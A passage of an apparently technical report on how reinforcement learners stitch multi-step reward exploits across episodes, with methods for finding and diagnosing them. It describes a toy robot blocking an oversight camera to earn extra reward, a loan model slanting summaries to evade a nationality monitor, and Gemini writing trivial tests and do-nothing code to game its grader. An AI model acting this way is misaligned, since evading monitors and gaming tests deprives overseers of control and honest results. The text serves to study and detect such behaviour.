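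Enlarging the standard critic from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 units, arranged in two blocks, also improved success in the Few-to-Many test and narrowed the gap for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. CRL, Monte Carlo DQN and TD C-learning gained most. If a Monte Carlo learner fails to join episodes in a small-scale experiment, that is therefore only weak evidence that a larger model trained the same way would fail too.

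The network's design may also matter. A quasimetric network estimates the distance from one state to another, and its estimate of the direct distance can never be longer than a route through a third state. If it learns that S is close to J and J is close to the goal, it must also place S fairly close to the goal, even without bootstrapping. In the box-moving tests, such a network did worse than CRL, perhaps because every journey in them is equally easy in both directions. By contrast, *Scaling Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances* combines this kind of network with multistep Monte Carlo returns and reports stitching on a real robot arm.

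Bortkiewicz and colleagues list several limitations. They used a simple grid with few actions, rewarded the agent only for finishing, and compared only a few algorithms. The agent also chose actions directly from the value estimates, so the results don't cover methods that train a separate policy, such as PPO.

The 2026 conference version has a new title, *Is Temporal-Difference Learning the Only Path to Stitching in RL?*, and a more cautious abstract. According to the 2025 abstract, the gap between TD and Monte Carlo methods was much smaller than the gap between small and large networks. The new abstract replaces that comparison with the claim that TD's advantage shrinks as networks grow. It still concludes that Monte Carlo methods often stitch and that larger critics help both kinds of method.

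### How soon episodes cross

Cheikhi and Russo provide a way to measure how much TD gains from shared states when the learner uses a lookup table. They pair the random trajectories that could follow one state, s, with those that could follow another, s′, so that paired trajectories meet as early as possible on average. The pairing doesn't change how likely each trajectory is. The trajectory crossing time, H, is the expected number of steps until one trajectory in a pair enters a state that the other has visited.

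The two trajectories can be in that state at different times, as in the camera example, where one robot reaches the junction after ten steps and another starts there. If trajectories share no earlier state, they count as crossing when both have ended.

Crossing time matters most when the learner compares two options. Once two trajectories reach a common state, they have the same expected future return, so TD uses the same estimate for both. Any error in that estimate cancels when the learner subtracts one option's value from the other's. A Monte Carlo learner instead uses a separate return for each trajectory, which includes all the randomness up to the end of the episode.

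For a large number n of episodes, Cheikhi and Russo prove these limits on the mean squared error (MSE) of the estimated difference:

TD: n × MSE ≤ 2 × σ²max × H / min(P(s), P(s′))

Monte Carlo: n × MSE ≥ σ²min × (T(s)/P(s) + T(s′)/P(s′))

P(s) is the probability that an episode visits s, and T(s) is the expected length of an episode that starts at s. σ²max and σ²min are the largest and smallest variances that a single step adds. The Monte Carlo limit applies when no episode visits both s and s′.

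Suppose half the episodes visit each state, every step adds the same variance σ², and both kinds of episode last T steps. The Monte Carlo error is then at least 4Tσ²/n, and the TD error is at most 4Hσ²/n. If episodes last 120 steps (T = 120) and cross after two (H = 2), TD's error is at most a sixtieth of Monte Carlo's. If the state is a full transcript, episodes that have diverged cross only when they end, so the bounds no longer guarantee TD an advantage.

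Cheikhi and Russo use a pooling coefficient for the value of a single state. With plenty of data, it equals TD's error divided by Monte Carlo's. It depends on what share of the visits to later states came through that state, with more weight on later states whose outcomes are more uncertain. After the robot blocks the camera, J is the only state with an uncertain outcome, and nine of its ten visits came after a block. The coefficient is therefore 0.9, which means TD's error is only 10% lower than Monte Carlo's. If 91 episodes started at J instead of one, the coefficient would be 0.09. For transcripts that all grow from their original prompts, the coefficient is always 1.

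Neither number can rule out a stitched exploit. Both measure how accurately a learner estimates the value of the recorded behaviour, averaged over many episodes, but an exploit may need only one rare junction. In the camera data, pooling gives TD evaluation only a 10% advantage, yet Q-learning still finds the exploit.

### Listing candidate junctions

An assessor can look for these rare junctions by searching the dataset backwards from the faulty rewards. This requires the recorded transitions and the exact input to the value function.

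1. Write down everything the value function receives, including step counters, history and summaries. Give two states the same label only if these inputs are identical.
2. Build a graph with one node for each label and an arrow for each recorded transition, keeping the episode number and reward on every arrow.
3. Mark the transitions with undeserved rewards, and follow the arrows backwards from each until they reach a normal starting state.
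4. For each path found, check whether any single episode contains all of it in order. If none does, list the states where the path switches from one episode to another.
5. Add up the rewards along the path, with any discount, and compare the total with the best return from legitimate behaviour at the same start.

In the camera data, the search starts at the double push and moves back to J. Nine arrows lead into J from S, which is a normal start. The path has a return of 1.9, compared with 1 for pushing in one box, and no episode contains both moves, so J goes on the list. The search should allow more than one switch between episodes, because an agent crossing all three parts of the LMRL-Gym maze has to combine segments from at least three episodes.

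If the dataset is large, the assessor can begin by counting how many states occur in more than one episode. If very few do, as in the chess endgames, the exact search will probably find little, but a neural network could still connect the episodes.

Finding near matches requires a measure of similarity between states. One option is to take the states where faulty rewards become reachable and compare the value network's internal representations of them with its representations of states in other episodes. This shows which states the learner treats alike, but not whether the exploit would work from both. The assessor can set a similarity threshold by comparing pairs that should match, such as the same layout at different step counts, with random pairs that shouldn't.

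Another option is temporal distance, the number of steps the agent would need to get from one state to another. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses learned temporal distances to build its graph of possible joins. *ASTRO* (2025) uses them to choose reachable states in other trajectories, then checks the connecting actions by simulating where they lead. A box one square away from blocking the camera might be two moves from J, or it might be impossible to move there, and comparing images wouldn't show which.

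*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) trains a network to measure how far the continuations of two language-model agent interaction histories diverge. It compares runs of the same task at the same depth. A search for junctions would have to drop that restriction, because a setup often ends late in one episode while the exploit segment starts early in another.

If a simulator is available, the assessor should restore the state at the end of each candidate setup and replay the recorded exploit segment from there. If the replay earns the reward, the setup and the exploit can be joined in that environment. If it doesn't, the assessor should keep the candidate on the list and note the failure, since the learner may still assign the setup a high value.

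## Value errors that create false exploits or hide real ones

Bootstrapping passes the value at the junction back to the setup whether or not that value is correct. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for an exploit that doesn't exist, or fail to learn a real one.

### An action the robot has never tried

Suppose the robot has a third action at J, ramming the camera, which appears in none of the twenty episodes. A neural network still produces a value for it by extrapolating from other actions and states. If that value is 5, ramming becomes the best action at J, and Q-learning's target for blocking is −0.1 + 5 = 4.9. The robot will block the camera and then ram it. If ramming actually earns nothing, the robot's return is −0.1, compared with the 1 it would get for pushing in one box.

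If the robot is still collecting episodes, its own attempts correct the error. Each attempt adds a transition with a reward of 0. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate falls from 5 to 2.5 and then to 1.25. After the second attempt, the double push again has the highest value at J and the target for blocking returns to 1.9, so the robot switches from the false exploit to the real one.

With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the error, because no recorded transition contains ramming. The learner never computes a target for that action, so its value changes only as a side effect of updates to other actions. More training on the same data could leave the value at 5 or raise it further.

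### Maxima over noisy estimates

Errors can also produce a false exploit when the data contain every action. As van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to value it, so it tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high. If m actions have the same true value, and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is too high on average by

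ε × (m − 1) / (m + 1)

With ten actions and errors of up to 0.5, the excess is about 0.41. Suppose every action at J really earns 0, the setup takes three moves, and the robot has ten equally good actions at each state along the way. Each of the three maxima adds 0.41, so the first move of the setup scores −0.1 + 3 × 0.41 = 1.13, which is more than the 1 for pushing in one box.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimating every action equally would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. In the camera example, the overestimation is unequal. Pushing in one box ends the episode, so its target is only the recorded reward, while the target for blocking includes a maximum because it leads to a state with further choices. Overestimation therefore favours setups over actions that finish the task.

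In tests on Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared the values that a deep Q-network predicted with the returns its best policy achieved. The predictions were consistently too high in the six games they show. In two of those games the overestimation was extreme, and scores fell when it began. These agents collected their own episodes, so acting in the environment doesn't remove the problem by itself. After a failed attempt lowers one estimate, the highest remaining estimate can also be too high.

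Their remedy, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with an older copy. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls this only a partial fix, because the copy isn't independent of the network. Double DQN also doesn't remove the real camera exploit, since both networks learn after repeated passes through the data that the double push earns 2.

*Deep Double Q-learning* defines an overestimate as a value higher than what the agent would get by following its current estimates. The 1.9 for blocking is not an overestimate under that definition.

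### States that look alike

A third kind of error occurs when a network gives similar values to states that look alike but lead to different outcomes. Suppose J′ is the same as J except that the box stands one square to the side of the camera's line of sight. The camera will see the first box go in and end the episode, so J′ is worth 1, not 2. If the network gives J′ the same value as J, the moves leading to J′ score 1.9. The robot then makes a detour that returns 0.9, slightly less than it could have received by pushing in one box immediately.

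The same confusion can hide the real exploit. If the network gives J and nine look-alike states their average value, (2 + 9 × 1) / 10 = 1.1, blocking is worth exactly 1 and has no advantage.

*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) studied how such errors spread. In its simulation, an agent moved at random in two rooms separated by a wall, with a reward in the lower room only. The network received the agent's coordinates, which are almost the same on either side of the wall, although the agent can't cross it. The errors stayed close to the wall with Monte Carlo learning but spread far into the upper room, where the true value is zero, with TD. This happened because TD calculated each point's target from neighbours whose values were already too high. The estimates in the lower room seemed too low, so some error may have spread the other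 way too.

The paper also analyses a simple chain of states whose true values are all zero, but where the network's limitations force it to give the first state a value of α. At s steps from that state, TD's estimate settles at α × rˢ, where r gets closer to 1 as the discount factor γ does. If the agent steps towards the faulty state 60% of the time, r is about 0.73 when γ is 0.9 and 0.96 when γ is 0.99. Ten steps away, 5% of the error remains with the lower γ and 64% with the higher one. Engineers use a high γ when they want an agent to plan far ahead, so leakage is worst in the settings where long exploits are worth learning.

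Penedones and colleagues observed this leakage while estimating the value of a fixed policy, so it doesn't depend on taking a maximum. Replacing Q-learning with a method that follows the current policy would not prevent it.

### Small errors over long chains

In the camera data, blocking the camera is worth 0.9 more than pushing in one box. Suppose a longer version of the exploit has the same true advantage but needs 50 more backups than the legitimate plan, and each backup makes the estimate another 0.02 too low. The extra backups then add an error of 50 × 0.02 = 1, which is larger than the 0.9 advantage, so the robot pushes in one box.

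*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that along a deterministic chain with a known final value, the error in a state's estimate is exactly the sum of the one-step errors after it, where a one-step error is the gap between an estimate and its own target. The TD loss is the average of the squares of these gaps, so gaps of 0.02 give a loss of only 0.0004. An engineer watching the training loss would probably not notice the errors adding up.

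Errors that vary at random partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of backups:

typical error at the start ≈ √(number of backups × TD loss)

For 50 backups and a loss of 0.0004, this gives about 0.14, far too little to remove a lead of 0.9. Removing it would take about 2,000 backups with random errors of this size. Whether an exploit survives a long chain therefore depends heavily on whether the errors share a direction, which the loss doesn't measure.

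In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a simulated combination lock. The lock has up to 4,096 states in a row, each with one correct action that moves the agent forward and one wrong action that sends it back to the start. They trained one deep Q-network with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step network's values were much further from the truth, and its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks and lower learning rates made little or no difference. Because the measurements give the size of the errors but not their direction, they support the idea that long chains make values unreliable but don't show that long chains always hide exploits.

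Park and colleagues then trained four standard offline methods on datasets of up to a billion transitions from simulated robots. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at moving eight cubes. Value errors explain only part of these failures. One of the methods was plain imitation, which learns no values, and success on the cube task also required splitting the policy into a high-level part that sets subgoals and a low-level part that reaches them.

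### Newer methods for long tasks

These results were the basis for Park's statement in December 2025 that no off-policy method yet scaled to complex, long tasks. Work from 2026 weakens that statement but doesn't overturn it. Several methods now reduce the build-up of bias in TD learning, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) still treats it as a common problem.

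HQL, a method from Xu and colleagues, extends a target through a recorded action only if the critic assigns that action a value at least as high as that of the best of several actions proposed by a policy that imitates the data. Otherwise it uses a one-step target. On eight simulated manipulation tasks with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps, a version of HQL that plans 25 steps at a time succeeded 82% of the time, against 53% for the better of two methods with fixed multi-step targets. However, these results come from a single training seed, and the agents collected new experience after the offline phase. On another set of tasks, HQL averaged 40% success after offline training and 74% after online training, and in the hardest humanoid maze it reached only 28%. HQL improves performance on long tasks but does not yet solve them reliably from a fixed dataset.

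Greater accuracy also makes real exploits easier to learn. In the camera data, fixed multi-step targets can hide the exploit because they include the robot's recorded idling, but HQL, Xu and colleagues' method, takes its value for J from the best proposal. If it draws 16 proposals from the recorded behaviour, at least one is a double push about 81% of the time, so J is worth 1.63 on average and blocking is worth 1.53. HQL would therefore learn the exploit, and eight proposals would be enough.

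*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) adds penalties to ordinary one-step learning. One penalty raises an action's estimated value if that estimate is lower than the rewards the agent went on to collect plus the estimated value of the state it reached. This comparison can skip many steps, so it would help restore an exploit that a small downward bias had hidden. Another penalty lowers a recorded action's value if it is too high to be consistent with the best value available earlier in the episode. Both penalties apply only to recorded actions, so neither would directly lower the false value of 5 for ramming the camera.

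Transitive RL shortens the chain of updates by combining two estimates at a midpoint. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transitive RL* that a TD learner needs T − 1 recursive updates to carry value across an episode of T steps, but repeated halving needs only about log₂ T in the best case. For 1,024 steps, that is 10 updates instead of 1,023. The algorithm picks its midpoints at random rather than halving exactly, and for a lookup table they prove that the expected number of updates is at most log T / log(4/3), or about 24 for 1,024 steps.

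The table gives success rates on three long tasks with a billion transitions each.

| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13% | 37% | 51% |

The number of recursions overstates the benefit, because each update combines two estimates and carries over the errors in both. If every combination added the same overestimate to the distance to the goal, the total error would still grow in proportion to the length of the path, as it does with TD. The success rates are better evidence that the method helps than the logarithmic number of recursions is.

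Transitive RL also loses much of the ability to join episodes. Choosing the best midpoint from the whole dataset would repeat the problem of taking maxima over noisy estimates, because a single overvalued midpoint could be chosen. Park and colleagues therefore take the start, midpoint and goal of each update from the same episode, and they found that random midpoints did much worse. In the camera data, no episode contains both S and the state with both boxes in the hole, so a lookup table would never update the value of getting from one to the other. A network could still generalise to that pair. The method also applies only to goal-reaching tasks and assumes a deterministic environment. Park and colleagues leave ordinary rewards for future work.

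### What pessimism removes and what it keeps

Pessimistic offline methods lower the value of actions that the data cover poorly. One simple version subtracts a penalty of c/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in a given state, and gives the lowest possible value to actions that never appear. In the camera data, ramming the camera gets that lowest value, so the false exploit disappears.

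The real exploit can survive. Blocking appears nine times and the double push once, so blocking is worth

−0.1 − c/√9 + 2 − c/√1 = 1.9 − 1.33c

Pushing in one box appears ten times and is worth 1 − 0.32c. The robot still chooses the exploit if c is below about 0.88. If the dataset were a hundred times larger with the same proportions, it would choose the exploit for any c below about 8.8. Pessimism penalizes plans that the data support poorly, whether or not anyone wanted the reward, so a well-covered exploit is penalized as little as an equally well-covered legitimate plan.

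The penalties also add up along a chain. With c at 0.1, a setup of 50 moves that each appear nine times in the data loses 50 × 0.1/3 = 1.67, which outweighs a lead of 0.9. A pessimistic learner may therefore miss a long exploit in a small dataset and learn it from a larger one, even with the same reward and algorithm.

Pessimism does little about confusion between J and J′ when the data cover both states well, because neither state gets a large penalty. If the algorithm estimates coverage with a network that can't tell the two states apart, it will treat both as even better covered than they are.

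### The survival instinct

Under some conditions, pessimism also protects against a bad reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. On a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, agents trained on these wrong rewards often did better than the policy that collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

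In a small grid world, an agent should reach a key and avoid lava, and the recorded episodes ended early whenever it touched the lava. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to anything outside the data, so it tends to stay where the recorded episodes continue. Episodes that reached the key continued the longest, so the agent goes to the key whatever the reward is. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

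Their theorem has three main conditions, along with some technical ones:

- The data must cover every state and action that the best policy would visit.
- The algorithm must be sufficiently pessimistic.
- The data must have a positive bias, meaning that policies which stay within the data and do well on the wrong reward also do nearly as well as possible on the true one.

The third condition often fails. When the data came from several different policies, agents with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents with the true reward, because only some of the many ways to stay within the data were good. On a running task where every episode had the same length, the agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Conservative Q-learning almost always failed with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking task. Li and colleagues also warn that if the data are biased against what the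 user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

The camera data do not meet the third condition either. They contain every transition in the exploit, so avoiding unfamiliar situations would not stop a learner from using it. The survival instinct would help only if the data lacked a transition that the exploit needs, such as the double push.

### Telling a false exploit from a real one

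The most direct check is to run the trained agent many times from S and compare its average return with the value it predicted there. The comparison has to use new episodes, because even a correct prediction conflicts with the recorded blocks.

A second check is to train several critics on the same data from different random starting weights. Their value estimates will probably differ for ramming the camera, because no data constrain its value, and should all be about 2 for the double push. Agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than disagreement, since networks with the same design may fail to distinguish the same states.

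The third check is to count how often the agent's preferred action from the exact junction state appears in the data, and to look at what reward followed.

| Case | Predicted return from S | Actual return | Separate critics | Records of the preferred action at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real exploit | 1.9 | 1.9 | Agree | At least one, with a reward of 2 |
| Untried action | 4.9 | −0.1 | Probably disagree | None |
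| Look-alike state | 1.9 | 0.9 | May agree | None with a reward of 2 |
| Real exploit hidden by errors | 1 | 1 | May agree | The agent never goes to the junction |

In the last case, the prediction is correct because the agent pushes in one box and gets 1. Predicted returns can therefore match actual returns even when the data contain an exploit. To find it, an investigator would have to deliberately carry out the setup and the exploit segment.

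Chance can also make a poor plan pass two of the three checks. Suppose the box usually fails to block the camera's view, so the double push works only one time in twenty, but the single recorded attempt succeeded. The data then contain the action with a reward of 2, and the critics' estimates of its value agree. But the average return from blocking is 0.95, because the robot usually gets credit for only one box. A single test run could still return 1.9, so the first check needs many runs.

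## Testing whether a learned exploit came from separate episodes

Knowing that an exploit is real doesn't show how the agent learned it. A robot that blocks the camera and then pushes in both boxes may have joined two episodes, repeated a lucky success, planned the trick with a model of the grid, or begun training with a network that already favoured it. An investigator can narrow down the explanations in four steps: search the robot's experience for the whole exploit, retrain on that experience with two kinds of target, break the connection where the episodes join and retrain again, and trace when the values rose. These steps are not an established protocol, but combine controls from published experiments, most of which did not study exploits.

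### Checking that both parts matter

These steps make sense only if the exploit depends on both segments. Farquhar and colleagues checked this in another experiment, in which a language model handles loan applications. The model first summarises an application, and a monitor penalises any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepts or rejects the loan using only its summary. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time, so a model that ignores nationality can score at most 0.4 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because they learned to write more negative summaries for one nationality.

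Farquhar and colleagues then gave the same summaries to a copy of the model without this training. Early in training, the copy's decisions earned nearly as much reward as the trained model's, so the slanted summaries worked on almost any reader. By the end, the copy earned only about half as much, which means the trained model's two steps had come to depend on each other.

In the camera example, the equivalent check is to let the trained robot block the camera and then, at J, switch to the recorded behaviour, which idles there nine times in ten. The average return falls from 1.9 to 0.1, so the setup is worth very little without the exploit segment.

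### Searching for the complete exploit

A sensible cut-off for the search is the earliest saved version of the agent that prefers to block at S and to push in both boxes at J, whether or not it has yet done both in one episode. The investigator searches everything the learner could have used before then, including demonstrations, episodes from parallel copies of the agent, episodes that have since dropped out of the replay buffer, and any simulated or relabelled data. If the engineers saved the agent only once a day, a complete exploit on the day its preference changed could be either the cause or the result of the change.

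Exact moves vary, so the search should look for events instead, namely an episode in which a box enters the camera's line of sight and later two boxes go into the hole. None of the twenty episodes contains this sequence, which rules out reinforcement of a complete exploit.

That conclusion requires a complete record. Suppose the developer saves a random tenth of its episodes, and the run contained twelve complete exploits, the number the averaging Monte Carlo learner needed. A search of the saved episodes would miss all twelve with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%. A return-conditioned method can learn from a single complete exploit, which the search would miss 90% of the time.

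### Retraining with two kinds of target

Finding no complete example of the exploit in the training episodes doesn't show that bootstrapping joined its steps. *AI Risk Demos*, a web page by the writer Gwern, points out that an agent planning with a model of its environment can find a bad strategy without carrying it out. A language model may also have learned the exploit from text before reinforcement learning began.

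The investigator therefore freezes the data and trains two new learners on it, one with the original bootstrapped target and the other with complete returns. Everything else stays the same, including network size, starting weights and number of updates. On the twenty episodes, Q-learning should value blocking at 1.9 and the Monte Carlo learner at −0.1, so only Q-learning should choose the exploit.

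Two published comparisons come close to this test. Amiranashvili and colleagues trained the same deep Q-learning set-up with either TD targets or returns over a fixed number of steps, and Bortkiewicz and colleagues built TD and Monte Carlo versions of two algorithms. But in both studies each agent collected its own episodes, so a difference in exploration could be mistaken for a difference in learning, as may have happened with the weak Monte Carlo DQN. Training both learners on the same frozen set of episodes removes this problem.

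The investigator should also copy the target from the run in question rather than from a paper. Bortkiewicz and colleagues, for example, write their TD target in Sarsa's form. On the camera data, that target would give blocking the same value as the Monte Carlo target does, so the comparison would show no difference between the two learners.

A Monte Carlo learner could fail to learn the exploit for reasons unrelated to stitching, such as a badly chosen step size. To rule this out, the investigator can add twelve complete exploits to the data and retrain the learner, which should then switch to the exploit. If it doesn't, its earlier failure isn't evidence about stitching.

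The comparison also needs several network sizes and several random seeds. Network size matters because larger critics helped Monte Carlo learners stitch in the box-moving tests. With three seeds for each target, a split of three exploits to none would occur by chance one time in 20 if the target made no difference. With five seeds for each target, a split of five to none would occur one time in 252.

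Learners retrained on frozen data can't correct a false value for an untried action, such as ramming the camera, so a retrained Q-learner might block the camera for a reason that played no part in the original run. The investigator should check whether each retrained agent blocks the camera and what it does afterward.

### Breaking the connection at the junction

If value reached the setup through J, breaking the connection there should remove the exploit. The most obvious way to break it is to delete transitions, but the result depends on which ones are deleted. The table shows what Q-learning with a lookup table learns after several changes to the twenty episodes, with every estimate starting at 0.

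| Change to the data | Value of blocking | Choice at S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | block the camera |
| Delete the double push at J | −0.1 | push one box |
| Delete all nine blocks | 0 | push one box |
| Delete eight of the nine blocks | 1.9 | block the camera |
| Relabel J in the episode that starts there | −0.1 | push one box |
| Delete nine of the ten single-box pushes | 1.9 | block the camera |

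Deleting the double push removes the exploit, but it also removes the only record of the faulty reward, so no learner could be expected to find the exploit afterward. Deleting all the blocks removes the evidence that the robot can reach J. Deleting only some of the blocks doesn't remove the exploit, because one is enough for Q-learning.

Relabelling is the best of these tests because it keeps every action and reward and changes only whether the learner treats the two visits to J as the same state. A neural network might ignore the new label, as it might ignore a step counter. In that case, the investigator can treat the nine blocking moves as ending the episode, which sets their targets to −0.1 and leaves all other targets unchanged. The last row of the table is a control, which shows that the result doesn't come simply from having less data.

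Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use similar reasoning to define user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call a learned policy user tampering if it differs from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect the user's preferences. Their comparison removes a causal link from the environment, so it tests whether the agent is exploiting that link. Relabelling J leaves the environment unchanged and tests how the agent learned to exploit the link.

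### Tracing when the values rose

Retraining can show that the data and the algorithm are enough to produce the exploit. To find out what happened in the original run, the investigator needs to measure the values of the double push at J and of blocking at S in each saved version of the agent.

If value passed back from J, it must have risen at J first. This happened in the sweeps through the twenty episodes, where the value of the double push rose one sweep before the value of blocking. If blocking rose first, the investigator should suspect another junction, a value error or a habit that the network had from the start.

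The timing of value changes can help distinguish stitching from ordinary discovery. If the value of blocking overtook the value of pushing in one box before the first complete exploit entered the data, that exploit can't have caused the change. The order of the changes isn't enough on its own, because Q-learning also passes value backwards when it learns from a complete exploit.

### Reading the results together

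The first row of this table gives the expected outcome for the twenty episodes, and the second gives it for the same episodes plus one complete exploit.

| Complete exploit in the data? | Q-learning | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with J relabelled | What the pattern rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Exploit | No exploit | No exploit | Repetition of a complete exploit, and any route that bypasses J |
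| Yes, one | Exploit | No exploit | Exploit | The episode that starts at J as a necessary source |
| No | Exploit | Exploit | Either | Bootstrapping as a necessary cause |
| No | Exploit | No exploit | Exploit | J as the only connection |
| No | No exploit | No exploit | No exploit | The frozen data and the algorithm as a sufficient cause |

The second row shows why retraining can't replace searching the data. One complete exploit among ten blocks raises the Monte Carlo average only to 0.1, so the Monte Carlo learner still pushes in one box while Q-learning uses the exploit. An investigator who compared the two learners without searching the data would see the same contrast as in the first row and might wrongly conclude that the robot had joined two episodes.

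If the data includes a complete example of the exploit, the investigator can delete that example and retrain. If Q-learning still finds the exploit, then either the complete example or the separate episodes would have been enough to learn it, and the investigator can tell which came first only from the dates in the original run.

In the third row, a large network may have joined the episodes without bootstrapping, or the starting weights may already have favoured blocking. Training from different starting weights would help to tell these two explanations apart. In the fourth row, the next step is to search again for junctions and run the checks that distinguish a real exploit from a false one. The last row usually means that something is missing, such as part of the log or a planning component that the investigator left out.

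### The camera and boxes in the original experiments

In the best-known demonstration, by Farquhar and colleagues, the rules of the environment show that no episode starts with the camera blocked, so there is no need to search the logs for one. The environment is a four-by-four grid with the hole in the bottom left corner and the camera at the other end of the bottom row, looking along it. Each episode lasts at most 50 steps and starts from a random layout with no box on the edge of the grid. Both boxes therefore start in the middle four squares, out of the camera's line of sight.

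The robot can therefore earn a second reward only in an episode in which it has already blocked the camera. The twenty-episode example has an episode that starts at J, but the published environment never produces one. In that environment, every episode that contains the faulty reward also contains the complete exploit, so no learner could stitch the exploit together from samples of separate episodes. Bootstrapping could at most join the double push to a quicker setup from another episode.

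Most of the published results for this grid come from value iteration, which needs no recorded episodes:

V(s) at step t = max over a of [expected reward + V(next state) at step t + 1]

The calculation starts with every value at zero. After M updates, rewards up to M steps ahead can influence the robot's choice, so M is its optimisation horizon. If the second box goes in on the thirtieth move, the reward for it can't affect the choice of first move until M reaches 30.

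As the horizon grows, the robot blocks the camera in more of the starting layouts. With a very short horizon, it may fail to deliver even one box unless it also receives the approval reward that Farquhar and colleagues propose as part of their remedy. They also tried larger grids, where both the intended behaviour and the exploit needed longer horizons. In another version, they used four partly transparent boxes and varied how many the robot needed to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it learned the exploit.

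Stuart Armstrong's own animated version, *Toy model of the AI control problem* (2017), gives the exact number of updates needed for each behavior on a similar grid. After 6 updates, the robot can put one box in the hole, and the camera then shuts it down. After 17, it blocks the camera and then pushes in two boxes, and after 20, it blocks the camera and then pushes in all of them. The whole table of values stops changing after 45 updates.

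These calculations show that the reward favours blocking the camera if the robot looks far enough ahead, but they don't show that any learner joined separate episodes.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a neural network on the grid with PPO. Averaged over ten runs, ordinary PPO converged on blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the released results, in which the robot carried out the exploit 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. These figures describe the original runs more precisely but don't replicate them. Heath's own training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

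Heath lists a discount factor of 1 among the main settings but does not list λ, which makes little difference to how this exploit originated. A million steps amount to at least 20,000 episodes. Every episode began with the camera unblocked, so PPO must have sampled complete exploits before it could learn that a second box earned reward.

### A deep Q-network on Armstrong's problem

Gwern's version of the toy problem looks like a better candidate because it uses Q-learning with a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a board of five by seven squares with six boxes. Each box that goes into the hole earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the episode ends if the bottom row has no box to block the camera at that moment. The board has too many possible layouts for a lookup table, so Gwern used a deep Q-network. The network began by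 choosing every action at random and explored less as training went on.

The network seemed to learn to deliver a box within 3,000 actions and, by 30,000, to push a box into the bottom row first, though the page notes that it is hard to tell what the network is doing. *AI Risk Demos* instead says that the strategy appeared "after perhaps 100,000 trials". Both figures seem to come from watching the agent on screen, so they give only a rough idea of when it learned the strategy.

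*AI Risk Demos* explains the slow learning by saying that the network has to find the whole sequence by chance before it assigns any value to the opening moves. This is true on this board because every episode starts from the same layout, with an empty bottom row, so the agent can't collect a second reward unless it has put a box there earlier in the episode. It isn't true of Q-learning in general, since a replay buffer lets the learner connect an old setup to a reward from another episode.

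Bootstrapping may still have helped the agent learn the exploit from fewer new successes. Once a complete exploit had entered the buffer, updates could pass its value to similar setups in thousands of older episodes. Measuring that effect would require training a Monte Carlo version of the agent on the same stored experience.

### A multi-step hack without any joining

The test-writing experiment clearly shows that a multi-step hack can arise without stitching. Farquhar and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model with policy gradients on 649 programming problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. In each episode, the model wrote ten tests and then the code. They ran the training ten times, each with a different random seed.

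A second copy of the model grades the tests. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 if neither does. The reward for passing the tests is at most 1, and the reward for writing them counts for a tenth as much. The model also loses 0.002 for every character of code. A 500-character solution therefore loses as much as it can gain by passing every test, so the reward strongly favors writing tests that a very short program can pass.

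The prompt tells the model that it is a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Gemini was already good at problems like these, so without this instruction training would have had little to improve. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt probably affects exploration in subtle ways, which limits what the experiment can show about how quickly a model would find the hack in normal use.

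After 300 to 400 training steps, the model made fewer obvious mistakes, but its tests were already narrower than those of a model trained with the myopic remedy. For a problem about capitalising the words in a sentence, almost all its tests used a single word. After about 500 steps, the hack was clear. When asked to sort a list, the model wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. Leaving out the call to Python's sorting function made the code eight characters shorter, which increased the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the model wrote programs that always returned the same value.

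Every episode contains both steps, so any episode in which trivial tests led to a high score is a complete example of the hack. The search would succeed immediately, and a learner using only complete returns should also be able to learn the hack.

The experiment wasn't purely Monte Carlo, though. The training used a replay buffer of eight trajectories and another language model to estimate values. The paper omits other details as proprietary, so readers can't tell whether an estimate for the second step was ever used in the training target for the first. Even if it was, the model could have learned the hack without it.

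### A recommender that polarises its users

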